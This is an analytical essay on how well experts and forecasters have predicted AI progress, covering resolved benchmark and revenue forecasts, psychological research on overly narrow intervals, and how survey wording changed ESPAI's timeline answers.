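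The AI Futures Project, a small research group, updates its timelines more often. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes its November 2026 revision. The group forecasts the arrival of an AI system so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, gave such a system a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. By November, all the forecasters expected it in 2027, assuming no major deliberate slowdown. Their main reason was a report by METR, which measures AI capabilities. The report estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI itself had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's model had put the chance of a speed-up that large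 by November below 4%.

Forecasters should revise a lot when they receive news they had thought very unlikely, provided the news is reliable. METR's estimate was rough, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times the historical pace, so how much to revise depended on how much to trust it. Economic forecasters seem to misjudge how much to trust their private information, but METR's report was public, and economists more often underreact to public news.

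We can't tell from Kokotajlo's revision which mistake he made, if any. His probability for arrival before 2029 started at 50%, which makes 2p − 1 zero, so movement would equal the fall in uncertainty whatever number he chose next. The same is true whenever an analyst measures the change in someone's probability of arrival before their old median year. A useful record would also need the group's probabilities for other fixed years, such as 2027 and 2035, at every update.

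## What resolved AI forecasts show

Few AI forecasts have reached their target dates, and published evaluations mostly compare the outcome with the panel's median. This can reveal bias but not whether the intervals were too narrow, because a median doesn't show the range forecasters considered likely. Where a survey also collected probabilities or quartiles, it would help to check whether the outcome fell outside the range they imply, and on which side.

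### Three years ahead: the 2022 tournament

By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had resolved. Three of them were about the best AI scores on MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages). A fourth asked when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a level it reached in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had put on what happened:

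| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

If the first three rows are the chances of a score at least that high, the outcomes were at about the 79th, 75th and 57th percentiles of the experts' distributions. All three are inside a central 80% interval, and the Olympiad result is outside. Three hits out of four is about what 80% intervals should produce, so the experts' intervals don't look too narrow. But all four outcomes showed faster progress than the experts' median forecast. The superforecasters did worse, with only the QuALITY score inside their 80% interval. These are group figures, and individuals may have stated narrower distributions.

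The chance of all four outcomes together can't be higher than the chance of the least likely one. A superforecaster with these probabilities would therefore have given the combination at most a 2.3% chance, and an expert at most 8.6%, however closely they thought the questions were related. Advances in the same kind of model lay behind all four results, so treating the questions as independent gives chances that are far too low, about 1 in 32,000 for the superforecaster and 1 in 500 for the expert.

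Forecasters underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Plants that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters' median was 0.32 million and the experts' was 0.60 million. Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters in both fields, so they were more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology. Across the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

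Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The median of all participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual, but it did not beat the trend rule. Both rules had an advantage because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that never happened. The result therefore doesn't show that extending the trend would have beaten the experts on AI benchmarks. These scores also can't be used to identify whose long-range forecasts to trust, because accuracy was almost uncorrelated with people's views on the risks by 2100.

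### One year ahead: the AI Digest survey

AI Digest's respondents made their forecasts for the end of 2025 around the start of that year. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the outcomes. Where the table gives two starting values, the second is from after OpenAI announced o3.

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 2.0%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
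| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 = human expert) | 0.60, then 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55.0%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

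Five of the seven outcomes were above the median and two were below. Seven coin tosses would produce five or more heads 23% of the time, and two of the five high outcomes were almost exactly on the median. This is little evidence of a general bias, although the respondents were unusually bullish, with half expecting HLMI by 2030. Those who expected it by then were no more accurate than the rest.

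The larger misses had different causes. Some respondents thought AI companies would avoid publishing high Cybench scores, because a model good at cybersecurity might attract unwelcome scrutiny. On SWE-bench Verified, some expected scores to rise quickly towards 90%, as benchmark scores often do once they start climbing. Some RE-Bench forecasts were above 1.82, the highest average score the tasks allow, so those respondents had probably not checked the limit.

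The revenue forecasts were too low partly because the questionnaire gave an outdated starting value. Its $4.7 billion used an OpenAI figure from August 2024, and by the end of that year the total was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the figure respondents saw. The same growth from $6.4 billion would have given about $22 billion, so the outdated figure explains roughly half of the miss in proportional terms. The other half came from underestimating growth, since revenue grew nearly fivefold.

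Survey respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of the risks from its own models. The median probabilities were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. All three ratings went up. The average squared error of these probabilities is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%, but three questions are too few to support a firm conclusion.

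Only the respondents' intervals could show whether they were overprecise, and about two-thirds of them didn't give any.

### Forecasts from the LEAP panel

LEAP panelists give quartiles, which allows a rough check on the width of their intervals. Murphy and colleagues report the panel's summer 2025 forecasts of the best FrontierMath score. The ranges in the table run from the median of the panelists' 25th percentiles to the median of their 75th percentiles. These ranges may not match any one panelist's interval, but they give an idea of the typical width.

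| Date | Experts' median and range | Public's median and range |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 31% (23% to 41%) | 27% (20% to 35%) |
| End of 2027 | 55% (38% to 70%) | 38% (28% to 50%) |
| End of 2030 | 75% (52% to 93%) | 50% (36% to 65%) |

The score at the end of 2025, 40.7%, was just inside the experts' range and above the public's. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, puts the best score at 94% by September 2026. Because a best score can't go down, it will be at least 24 points above the experts' upper quartile for the end of 2027 and at least one point above their upper quartile for 2030. About 23% of the experts correctly expected a score of at least 90% by 2030, but even they probably expected it years too late.

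AI Digest's respondents, forecasting up to a year ahead, came closer to the end-2025 score than LEAP's experts, who forecast about five months ahead. This may be due more to the starting values they saw than to skill. Many AI Digest respondents had seen o3's reported score of 24%, whereas LEAP told its panelists that the best score in Epoch AI's own tests was 19%.

Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who joined the LEAP panel in August 2025, gives two reasons why his forecasts underestimated the pace of AI progress. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new trend continued. He also misjudged the size of benchmark gains. He argues that a rise from 2% to 4% is the same size as one from 10% to 20%, not one from 10% to 12%.

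FrontierMath scores show both the appeal and the limits of this second point. The best score rose from 2.0% in late 2024 to 40.7% a year later. Extending that rise in a straight line gives about 70% by September 2026. Extending it in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), gives about 90%, much closer to the actual 94%. But even a log-odds trend can be unreliable when it rests on a few months of data. In the summer of 2025, a log-odds line through the 2.0% and April's 19% would have predicted about 95% by the end of that year, more than double the actual score.

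Some of the other misses were smaller than they look:

- **LiveCodeBench Pro.** This benchmark consists of programming problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected the best score on the hard problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025. A reader commented that the score rested on 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. With so few, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 58%. Todd gives 53% for the end of 2025, which would be eight problems out of 15. The forecast for 2026 still looks too low, but the five-year gap on the 2030 forecast partly reflects a very small test.
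- **METR's time horizon.** METR estimates how long a software task, measured by the time a human expert needs, AI can complete with 80% success. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the longest such task by the end of the year. The medians were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes three days before the survey closed. The experts' median could still prove right, but only if progress nearly stopped for seven months. Todd had forecast 6 hours, with a range of about 5 to 9.
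- **AI at work.** Most panelists expected AI to assist with about 4% of work by the end of 2025, according to Todd, and the figure was 5.7%. But LEAP had given them a starting value of 2%, which the researchers behind it later revised to about 4.1%. Panelists had therefore expected the share to double, when it actually rose by about 40%. They were too low on the level and too high on the growth.

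Revenue again exceeded the forecasts. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and it reached $100 billion in July. *AI 2027*, a scenario of unusually rapid progress, put the leading company's annualized revenue at $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion. Yet Todd thinks his own forecast for the end of the year, $225 billion across the leading companies, may be too high. He also finds that company leaders were mostly slightly too optimistic, because developments they expected within six months took six to 18 months.

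Todd counts three of his forecasts inside his intervals and two outside, both because progress was faster than he expected. If these were LEAP's usual 50% intervals, two or three misses out of five are normal, and two misses would fall on the same side half the time by chance. One of the misses may be smaller than he reports. He says he forecast a FrontierMath score of 32% for the end of 2026, but LEAP asked about the ends of 2025, 2027 and 2030. The expert median for 2025 was close to 32%. If he meant 2025, his forecast was 9 points too low rather than 62.

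### The Millennium Prize Problems

The most striking miss is in mathematics. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a prize for solving each of seven important open problems, and by 2025 mathematicians had solved only one. More than 1,000 AI researchers answered a further round of ESPAI in December 2024, which AI Impacts reported on in September 2026. According to Todd, their median date for AI to solve an open problem of this kind was about 2054. In September 2026 AI seems to have solved one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, though formal validation could take several years. By October AI had also solved hundreds of other important open problems.

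A median of 2054 leaves half the probability for earlier dates, so a 28-year error doesn't by itself mean the interval was wrong. Suppose a researcher with that median thought the chance of a solution was the same every year. She would have given about a 4% chance of a solution by September 2026 and a 10% chance by 2029, so the solution would fall before her central 80% interval. The 10% dates that respondents actually gave would be a better test than this assumed constant rate. Half of the respondents in earlier rounds gave such a date, and AI Impacts' *FAQ* describes the survey's rounds as very similar.

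LEAP asked a similar question in August and September 2025, when 277 experts estimated the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem or substantially help to solve one (Forecasting Research Institute, *Wave 2*, 2025).

| By | Lower quartile of experts | Median expert | Upper quartile of experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 3% | 10% | 20% |
| 2030 | 10% | 20% | 50% |
| 2040 | 30% | 60% | 81% |

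If the Navier–Stokes solution holds up, this single event, to which the median expert gave a 10% chance, is only weak evidence against that forecast. It is better evidence about which experts were right, because the upper quartile's figure for 2027 was about seven times the lower quartile's. Todd, despite his short timelines, had put the chance at 7%.

Many panelists with high forecasts cited a January 2025 remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that his company was close to solving one of the problems. Those with low forecasts tended to argue that current AI lacked the necessary creativity. But many also pointed out that the Clay Institute waits at least two years after publication before awarding a prize, which they thought made an award by 2027 or 2030 almost impossible. Their low probabilities therefore partly reflected the prize process rather than what AI could do.

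Seventeen forecasters on the forecasting site Metaculus had a wider distribution. In *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), their median was December 2035, with a 26.5% chance before 2030. Their question was also stricter, because the AI had to work independently and its proof had to appear in a peer-reviewed journal.

### Why the early misses lean one way

Nearly all the large misses on AI capabilities underestimated progress. This is partly because analysts scored some forecasts before their target dates. Suppose experts give perfectly calibrated quartiles for the best scores on 40 benchmarks at the end of 2030. About ten scores should end up above the upper quartile and ten below the lower one. By 2026 an analyst can already identify some of the ten high ones, because a best score that has passed the upper quartile can't fall back. She can't identify any of the low ones until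 2030. The FrontierMath forecasts for 2027 and 2030, the LiveCodeBench Pro forecast for 2030 and the Millennium Prize forecasts can also be judged early, but only as having underestimated progress.

Scorers can also pick the most striking misses. ESPAI asked about 39 tasks in 2023. If the 2024 list was about as long and the forecasts were well calibrated, about four tasks should still arrive before their 10% dates, and a writer looking back would naturally mention those. Remembered expectations are even easier to select. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), an essay on mathematics and AI, recalls that when FrontierMath launched, people felt AI would stay below 5% for years, and that it reached 10% to 25% within months. But the median forecast recorded by AI Digest's respondents at about that time was 40%.

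Questions with a fixed closing date avoid the timing problem, and their results are more mixed. In all four XPT results, progress was faster than forecast. In the AI Digest survey, four of the five benchmark scores were above the median forecast, two of them only slightly. The one LEAP benchmark forecast that has resolved, FrontierMath for 2025, was inside the experts' range. Open Philanthropy earlier analysed a Metaculus tournament on AI progress with cash prizes and found that forecasters had also underestimated benchmark progress, but had overestimated computing power, publication counts and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators.

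The tendency to underestimate benchmark scores seems to be real, since it appears in separate groups whose questions were fixed in advance. Its size is much harder to estimate because the questions overlap so heavily. Forecasters who misjudged the pace of progress between 2022 and 2026 were bound to be wrong about most of these benchmarks at once. Ten benchmark questions whose errors had a correlation of 0.6 would provide about as much evidence of bias as one and a half independent questions.

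This bias is the opposite of the one people often worry about in the surveys. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists among the surveys' limitations that they may attract researchers who are optimistic about the field, which would push the forecasts towards faster progress. On benchmarks, however, even the experts predicted slower progress than actually occurred.

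Forecasts of AI's effect on the wider economy have done better so far. Most forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and Todd, who agreed with them, finds that they were right. An analyst who had shifted all AI forecasts towards faster change because of the benchmark record would have made these ones worse. But they were easy to get right, since anyone who simply assumed no change would have made the same forecast. Harder tests have yet to resolve. Murphy and colleagues report that the median LEAP expert expects US white-collar jobs to grow by 2% between January 2025 and the end of 2030, compared with 6.8% if the recent trend continued. In May 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that AI could raise unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years, and most of that period is still ahead.

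## Whether the economic evidence applies to AI experts

Resolved AI forecasts are too few to show whether AI experts' intervals are too narrow, so for now the case rests mostly on an inference from economists:

1. Economists' intervals for outcomes a year or more ahead are too narrow.
2. The cause is a general feature of human judgement, not something peculiar to economics.
3. AI experts have no better protection against it than economists do.
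4. AI experts' long-range intervals are therefore probably too narrow as well.

The claim that economists are overconfident is fairly secure for output growth but less so for inflation, where it depends a lot on the questionnaire's bins. The claims about human judgement and about AI experts need evidence from other sources.

### Narrow intervals in the laboratory

Psychologists find the same overconfidence on questions outside economics. In the classic study, Alpert and Raiffa's *A progress report on the training of probability assessors* (2013), which first circulated in 1969, Harvard students gave their 25th and 75th percentiles for quantities such as US egg production in 1965. Half of the true values should have fallen between the two, but only about a third did, according to Block and Harper's *Overconfidence in Estimation* (1991). After the students saw their results and were urged to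 "Spread Those Extreme Fractiles!", the share rose to 43%. If their errors were normally distributed, their ranges needed to be 1.57 times as wide before the feedback and 1.19 times as wide after it to contain half of the true values.

People's ranges miss the true value more often when they know less about the subject. Block and Harper asked 100 psychology students for 50% ranges. For familiar quantities, such as the number of spokes on a bicycle wheel, the ranges contained the true value 49% of the time. For unfamiliar ones, such as the area of Singapore, they did so 29% of the time, or 38% if the students had first read a warning about overconfidence. The students realised that they knew less about the unfamiliar quantities and gave wider ranges for them, but not wide enough. Without the warning, their upper figure was typically 3.6 times their lower one for unfamiliar quantities and 1.7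 times for familiar ones. Economists' histograms also widen with the forecast horizon, but by too little.

Soll, Palley and colleagues (2023), in *Overconfidence in Probability Distributions*, offer an explanation. They asked people about quantities such as the commuting time of a randomly chosen worker in Philadelphia. Commuting times vary between workers, and people also don't know exactly how they vary. In three experiments, people's distributions were about as concentrated as the real ones, so they made too little allowance for their own ignorance. They were aware of that ignorance but didn't know how to include it in their distributions.

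In terms of variances, a well-calibrated answer needs

stated variance = variation in the world + variance of one's own error about where its centre is.

If an expert's intervals reflect only the variation in the world, her variance ratio is 1 plus the second term divided by the first. When the two terms are equal, the ratio is 2 and her 80% intervals contain 64% of outcomes. This is worrying for AI timelines because human-level AI has no past arrivals whose spread she could copy, so nearly all of her uncertainty is about how the process works. She might allow for the scatter of benchmark scores around a trend but not for the chance that the trend ends. Moore (2022), in *Overprecision is a property of thinking systems*, makes the related argument that people are overprecise because they neglect the ways they could be wrong, which are hard to consider in full when there are many.

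### Whether the task creates the error

Overconfidence depends partly on how the question is put, which counts against treating it as a general human tendency. Hansson, Juslin and Winman note in *Naïve Sampling and Format Dependence in Subjective Probability Calibration* that people's probability judgements are often fairly realistic, while the intervals they produce are extremely overconfident. Winman, Hansson and Juslin (2004) found in *Subjective Probability Intervals* that the bias almost disappeared when people judged the probability that a given interval held the answer, instead of producing the interval themselves.

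In an older experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, which Block and Harper describe, changing the question even reversed the error. People who named their 10th and 90th percentiles were overconfident, and their 80% ranges contained the true value 52% of the time. A second group estimated the probability that the true values lay below the first group's median answers, and was too cautious. Events it gave a 34% chance happened 26% of the time.

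ESPAI asks some respondents to name years and others to give probabilities for fixed dates, and the laboratory results suggest that the first group will be more overprecise. Even small changes in wording affect overconfidence. *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* (2020) reports that Soll and Klayman found people more overconfident when they gave a single 80% interval than when they estimated its two ends separately.

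Still, the error also appears when people aren't asked for intervals. *A Behavioral Demonstration of Overconfidence in Judgment* describes an experiment in which participants gave only a single estimate, knowing that the penalty for guessing too high was larger than for guessing too low, or the reverse. Someone who is unsure should move her estimate a long way from the side with the larger penalty. Participants moved theirs less than their actual knowledge warranted, so they behaved as if their probability distributions were too narrow.

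Another objection is that narrow intervals are sensible. *The case for overconfidence is overstated* points out that people usually want informative answers, and that a dinner guest who says he'll arrive "between 5 and 8" is calibrated but useless. A commenter replied that a researcher who asks for a 90% interval is asking for a wide one. Dorst (2023), in *Being Rational and Being Wrong*, argues more carefully that calibration scores are a good guide to how wrong someone's judgements were but a flawed one to how rational they were. That is a good reason not to call AI experts irrational if their intervals miss too often, but it doesn't make the intervals more reliable.

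### Forecasters who were nearly calibrated

Under good conditions, people forecasting real events can avoid most of this overconfidence. In *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017) analysed 494,552 forecasts by 2,860 people in a tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. The 344 questions, such as whether North Korea would test another nuclear device, stayed open for 114 days on average, and forecasters could update their forecasts at any time. Forecasters gave the answer they thought most likely an average probability of 65.4%, and that answer was correct 63.3% of the time.

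The researchers randomly assigned people to work alone or in online teams of about 15, and to receive an hour of training or none. The training told people to consider how often similar events had happened, average several opinions, use statistical models where they could, and watch for both overconfidence and excessive caution.

| Forecasters | Average confidence | Correct | Overconfidence (points) |
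|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 |
| Alone, trained | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 |
| In teams, untrained | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 |
| In teams, trained | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 |

Training mostly made forecasters less confident, and the effect lasted the whole forecasting year. Working in teams mostly made them more accurate. Among untrained forecasters, the difference in overconfidence between teams and individuals could have been due to chance.

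Campbell and Moore used nearly the same measure on the US SPF and found a gap of 30 points, so the geopolitical forecasters did much better than the economists. Their task was also easier in some respects, because most questions had only two possible answers and closed within months, and the forecasters saw their scores regularly. Both groups had trouble with certainty. When the geopolitical forecasters were 100% sure, they were right 84% of the time, compared with 90% when they were 95% sure.

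The political experts whom Philip Tetlock followed in an earlier project are probably the more relevant comparison for AI timelines. Moore and colleagues report that those experts were overconfident by 12 points on average, by over 20 points on long-term questions in their own field, and by only about 3 points on short-term questions outside it. An AI researcher who gives a date for human-level AI is also making a long-term forecast in her own field, so her forecast resembles those with the larger overconfidence, though Tetlock's figures don't separate the effect of the horizon from that of expertise.

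### Expertise, feedback and incentives

Knowing far more about AI than most people may not make AI researchers' intervals much more likely to contain the truth. In *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv (2008) asked 43 information technology professionals and 92 students in San Diego about both the technology industry and the students' university, so that each group were experts on one subject and novices on the other. On questions with percentages for answers, the experts' 90% intervals contained the truth 44% of the time and the novices' 41%. The experts' intervals were centred closer to the truth, but they were also narrower, which nearly cancelled the advantage. On questions about quantities, the experts did slightly better than the novices (43% against 36%).

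A second set of students expected the experts' intervals to contain the true value about 75% of the time. Readers of an AI survey may also overestimate how often experts' intervals contain the true value. Experts have better central estimates than the public, but this doesn't mean that their 80% intervals are better calibrated.

Economists remain overconfident despite decades of regular feedback, perhaps partly because the feedback is slow. A forecast of growth two years ahead takes two years to check, and a whole career contains only a few dozen outcomes. Weather forecasters can check a forecast of tomorrow's high temperature the next day. When Murphy and Winkler asked some of them for 50% ranges for that temperature, the ranges contained the actual temperature 45% of the time in one experiment and 54% in another. An AI researcher who forecasts the year when labour will be fully automated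 may retire before the forecast can be checked.

It isn't certain that good calibration comes from feedback. The geopolitical forecasters were well calibrated from the start and didn't improve over three years, although Moore and colleagues strongly suspect that scoring and feedback helped. Training may matter more. McKenzie and colleagues describe a study of auditors who received detailed instruction in probability distributions before estimating account balances. The auditors' 98% intervals contained 93% of the true values, and their 50% and 80% intervals were too wide.

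This evidence suggests that ESPAI's respondents have little protection against overconfidence, because AI Impacts chooses them for their publications rather than any forecasting record. LEAP's panelists are better protected, but its accuracy prizes can reward only forecasts that resolve soon enough for LEAP to pay them.

Incentives outside the survey could push AI experts toward bold forecasts or toward conventional ones. Moore and colleagues note that their volunteers had less to gain from bold claims than experts quoted in the media. An AI researcher publicly known for predicting short or long timelines may find it hard to give much probability to the opposite view. One who wants to seem reasonable may stay close to what colleagues say, which makes the experts appear to have reached the same view independently. Anonymity weakens both pressures, but it can't change a view that a researcher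 has already convinced herself of.

### Why AI questions are harder to transfer to

Economists forecast quantities, such as growth, that have been recorded for decades. Someone with no idea about next year's growth can use its historical spread and be roughly calibrated. HLMI will arrive at most once, and people can reasonably disagree about which past technologies to compare it with.

AI experts can disagree about whether a milestone has been reached. The 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL), which have very similar definitions. Yet the years by which the group gave each a 50% chance of happening were 69 years apart. If a change of wording can move the group's answer that far, an interval for either version that allows only for technical surprises is too narrow.

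Widening an interval is also harder for dates than for growth or inflation, where errors are a few percentage points on either side of a fairly stable average. Suppose an expert's median is 20 years away and her 80% interval runs from 8 to 50 years. Doubling both distances from the median puts the lower end four years in the past. Doubling them on a logarithmic scale, as *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50% subjective probability ranges* (2025) recommends for any positive quantity, gives about 3 to 125 years. Dates also have no upper limit, and if the expert puts any probability on "never", her variance isn't finite and a variance ratio is meaningless.

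An analyst who borrows the figure "twice as wide" from economics has to decide what it means for each quantity being forecast. Benchmark scores, for example, cannot exceed 100%. LEAP's experts typically expected a FrontierMath score of 75% at the end of 2030, with a range from 52% to 93%. Doubling that range directly would put its upper end at 111%, while doubling it in log-odds gives 28% to 98%. Revenue and computing power grow by multiples, so an error of a given size in the growth rate matters more each year.

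Forecasts can change the outcomes they predict. Economists have this problem too, since a central bank that sees a forecast of high inflation may raise interest rates. In AI, a forecast of rapid progress could attract investment that speeds progress up, or prompt restrictions that slow it down. Either possibility is a reason for a wider distribution, but nobody can say how much wider.

### Short forecasts and very long ones

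Economists' intervals for the current year have often been too wide, at least with the broader bins, so a rule that widens every interval would make some of them worse. That pattern is largely due to the arithmetic of annual averages, which doesn't apply to the best benchmark score at the end of December. That score can't fall below today's best, but a single new model can still raise it a lot in the last month. Intervals for short-term AI forecasts could therefore be too wide or too narrow, and the economic record is a poor guide to which.

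The tendency for overprecision to get worse the further ahead people forecast seems more general. Pickhardt and Wallace had 32 graduate students schedule production in a simulated factory and forecast events one, two or three "days" ahead. Outcomes fell outside the students' extreme values 7% of the time at one day, 24% at two and 32% at three.

How much worse it gets over decades is anyone's guess. Nobody has measured width errors at 20 years. ESPAI's first 20-year forecasts come due in 2036, and they will all depend on the same two decades of AI progress. Extrapolating from economists doesn't help much. In Clements's growth figures, the variance ratio was about 1.2 at four quarters and 3.1 at eight. Three simple ways of extending this to 20 years give very different answers:

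| Assumption | Variance ratio at 20 years | Coverage of 80% intervals |
|---|---|---|
| The ratio stays at its two-year level | 3.1 | 53% |
| Forecasters ignore their uncertainty about a trend | 22 | 21% |
| Each doubling of the horizon multiplies the ratio as much as the last one did | 82 | 11% |

The middle row comes from a model of steady growth. If a quantity's logarithm follows a trend plus independent yearly noise with variance σ², the noise contributes σ²T to the variance of the forecast error after T years. An error with variance τ² in the forecaster's estimate of the trend adds τ²T². A forecaster who allows only for the noise therefore has a variance ratio of 1 + (τ²/σ²)T, which grows without limit as T increases. Economic growth in a single distant year fits the top row better, because booms and recessions eventually fade. The middle row is more plausible for AI capabilities, because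 they accumulate, but experts who deliberately allow for a change of trend could do much better than any of the three rows implies.

### What can be borrowed

For AI timelines measured in decades, only the direction of economists' error carries over to AI experts. Their intervals are more likely to be too narrow than too wide, because the same error appears among economists, executives, political experts and students, and tends to be worst where people know least. This is a reason to distrust a narrow interval, but not to double the width of every expert's interval. *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50% subjective probability ranges* also raises the possibility that people who know about the bias have already widened their answers, as some of LEAP's superforecasters presumably have.

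These estimates apply only to questions that closely resemble the ones they came from. Economists' variance ratios of 2 to 4 are a reasonable first guess for LEAP's forecasts of ordinary economic quantities one or two years ahead, but a rough one, because the economists' surveys used bins and LEAP uses percentiles. LEAP uses the same two percentiles as Alpert and Raiffa did, so it is worth testing, as questions resolve, whether to widen its short-range intervals for unfamiliar quantities by a factor of 1.2 to 1.6. For yes-or-no events due within a year, results from the geopolitical tournament suggest that practised forecasters' probabilities need a correction of only a few percentage points, except when the forecasters claim to be certain.

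Economists' biases shouldn't carry over to AI experts, since they differ between variables and have changed sign over time. The slow movement of panel averages probably does carry over, because averaging people with noisy private information produces it in any field. But the size of the effect may not. Economists' average forecast moves a little less than halfway toward what the news implies, and that fraction depends on how much of the news is private. Much of the news about AI progress comes from public releases that every expert sees on the same day.

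## How to ask AI experts for a distribution

Survey organisers can choose how they question AI experts, and in the 2023 ESPAI that choice changed the answers by decades.

### How ESPAI's wording changed the dates

For HLMI, as for other milestones, AI Impacts decided at random which respondents named years and which gave probabilities for fixed dates. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reports the median answers before any curve fitting:

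| Respondents who named years | Respondents who gave probabilities |
|---|---|
| 10% chance within 5 years | 10% chance within 10 years |
| 50% chance within 20 years | 30% chance within 20 years |
| 90% chance within 50 years | 50% chance within 40 years |

Grace and colleagues fitted curves to the answers and put the 50% date 17 years away for the first group and 34 years away for the second, a gap in the same direction as in earlier rounds. They don't know which format is more accurate, so they weight the two equally.

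The question format seems to have shifted the distribution without widening it. In both groups, the 50% date is four times as far away as the 10% date. Going by laboratory experiments, the people who gave probabilities should have given wider distributions. The later half of their distribution might still be wider, but we can't tell because the fixed dates stopped at 40 years, when the median probability was only 50%.

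Asking about FAOL instead of HLMI made an even larger difference, putting the combined 50% date 69 years later. Among respondents who named years, the median answers were 40, 70 and 100 years for FAOL, compared with 5, 20 and 50 for HLMI. Grace and colleagues suggest several possible reasons. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. Before the FAOL question, respondents had considered four jobs, including surgeon and truck driver, and named one they expected to be among the last automated. They may also have thought more about physical work, or about when employers would adopt the technology.

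AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the people asked about FAOL should have had much the same views as those asked about HLMI. Yet the typical FAOL range, 40 to 100 years, doesn't include the typical HLMI median of 20 years. Each respondent saw one format and usually one definition, so their interval couldn't account for how differently they would have answered another version.

An analyst can estimate how much uncertainty is missing by treating the two definitions as versions of one question:

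total variance = average variance within each version + variance between the versions' centres.

The typical ranges imply variances in the logarithm of the number of years of about 0.81 for HLMI and 0.13 for FAOL, which average 0.47. The difference between the medians of 20 and 70 years adds 0.39, for a total of 0.86. Wording accounts for nearly half of this total, and the typical FAOL distribution would have to be about 2.6 times as wide to match it. These figures overstate the effect of wording if the two definitions describe different events. By the same method, accounting for whether experts name years or give probabilities would widen the typical HLMI distribution by only about 7%.

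### Separate limits and full histograms

One remedy for narrow intervals is to ask for each end separately. For an 80% interval, the organiser first asks for a value that the truth has a 90% chance of being above, and then for a value that it has a 90% chance of being below. This is logically the same as asking for both ends at once, but it makes people think separately about what could produce a low value and what could produce a high one.

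Soll and Klayman (2004), in *Overconfidence in Interval Estimates*, found that asking for each end of a range separately reduced overconfidence. People's 80% ranges contained the true value 39% of the time when they gave both ends together and 57% of the time when they gave them separately. If their errors were normally distributed, the ranges given together would have needed to be 2.5 times as wide to contain the true value 80% of the time, and those given separately 1.6 times as wide. ESPAI and LEAP already ask for separate percentiles, so they probably get this benefit.

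Surveys can go further by dividing all the possible values into ranges and asking for a probability for each, as the US SPF does. Haran, Moore and Morewedge (2010), in *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment*, argued that this makes people consider extreme values they would otherwise overlook. They asked 103 Pittsburgh residents to forecast the city's high temperature a month ahead in three ways, and calculated a 90% interval from each.

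| Method | Intervals containing the actual temperature | Average width |
|---|---|---|
| Both ends together | 74% | 24°F |
| Each end separately | 74% | 33°F |
| Probabilities for every range | 88% | 32°F |

Asking for the two ends of each interval separately made the intervals wider on average but no more likely to contain the outcome. Part of the increase in average width came from eight very wide intervals, which didn't make the other intervals any wider.

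In a second experiment, on temperatures in Washington, intervals calculated from full histograms contained the outcome 74% of the time. Ordinary 90% intervals contained it 29% of the time, but only 24 people gave them. Everyone in each experiment forecast the temperature in one city over a few days, so the results are better evidence that histograms work better than ordinary intervals than that either method is well calibrated. In a third experiment, people who had filled in histograms also considered a wider range of values when they later gave ordinary intervals.

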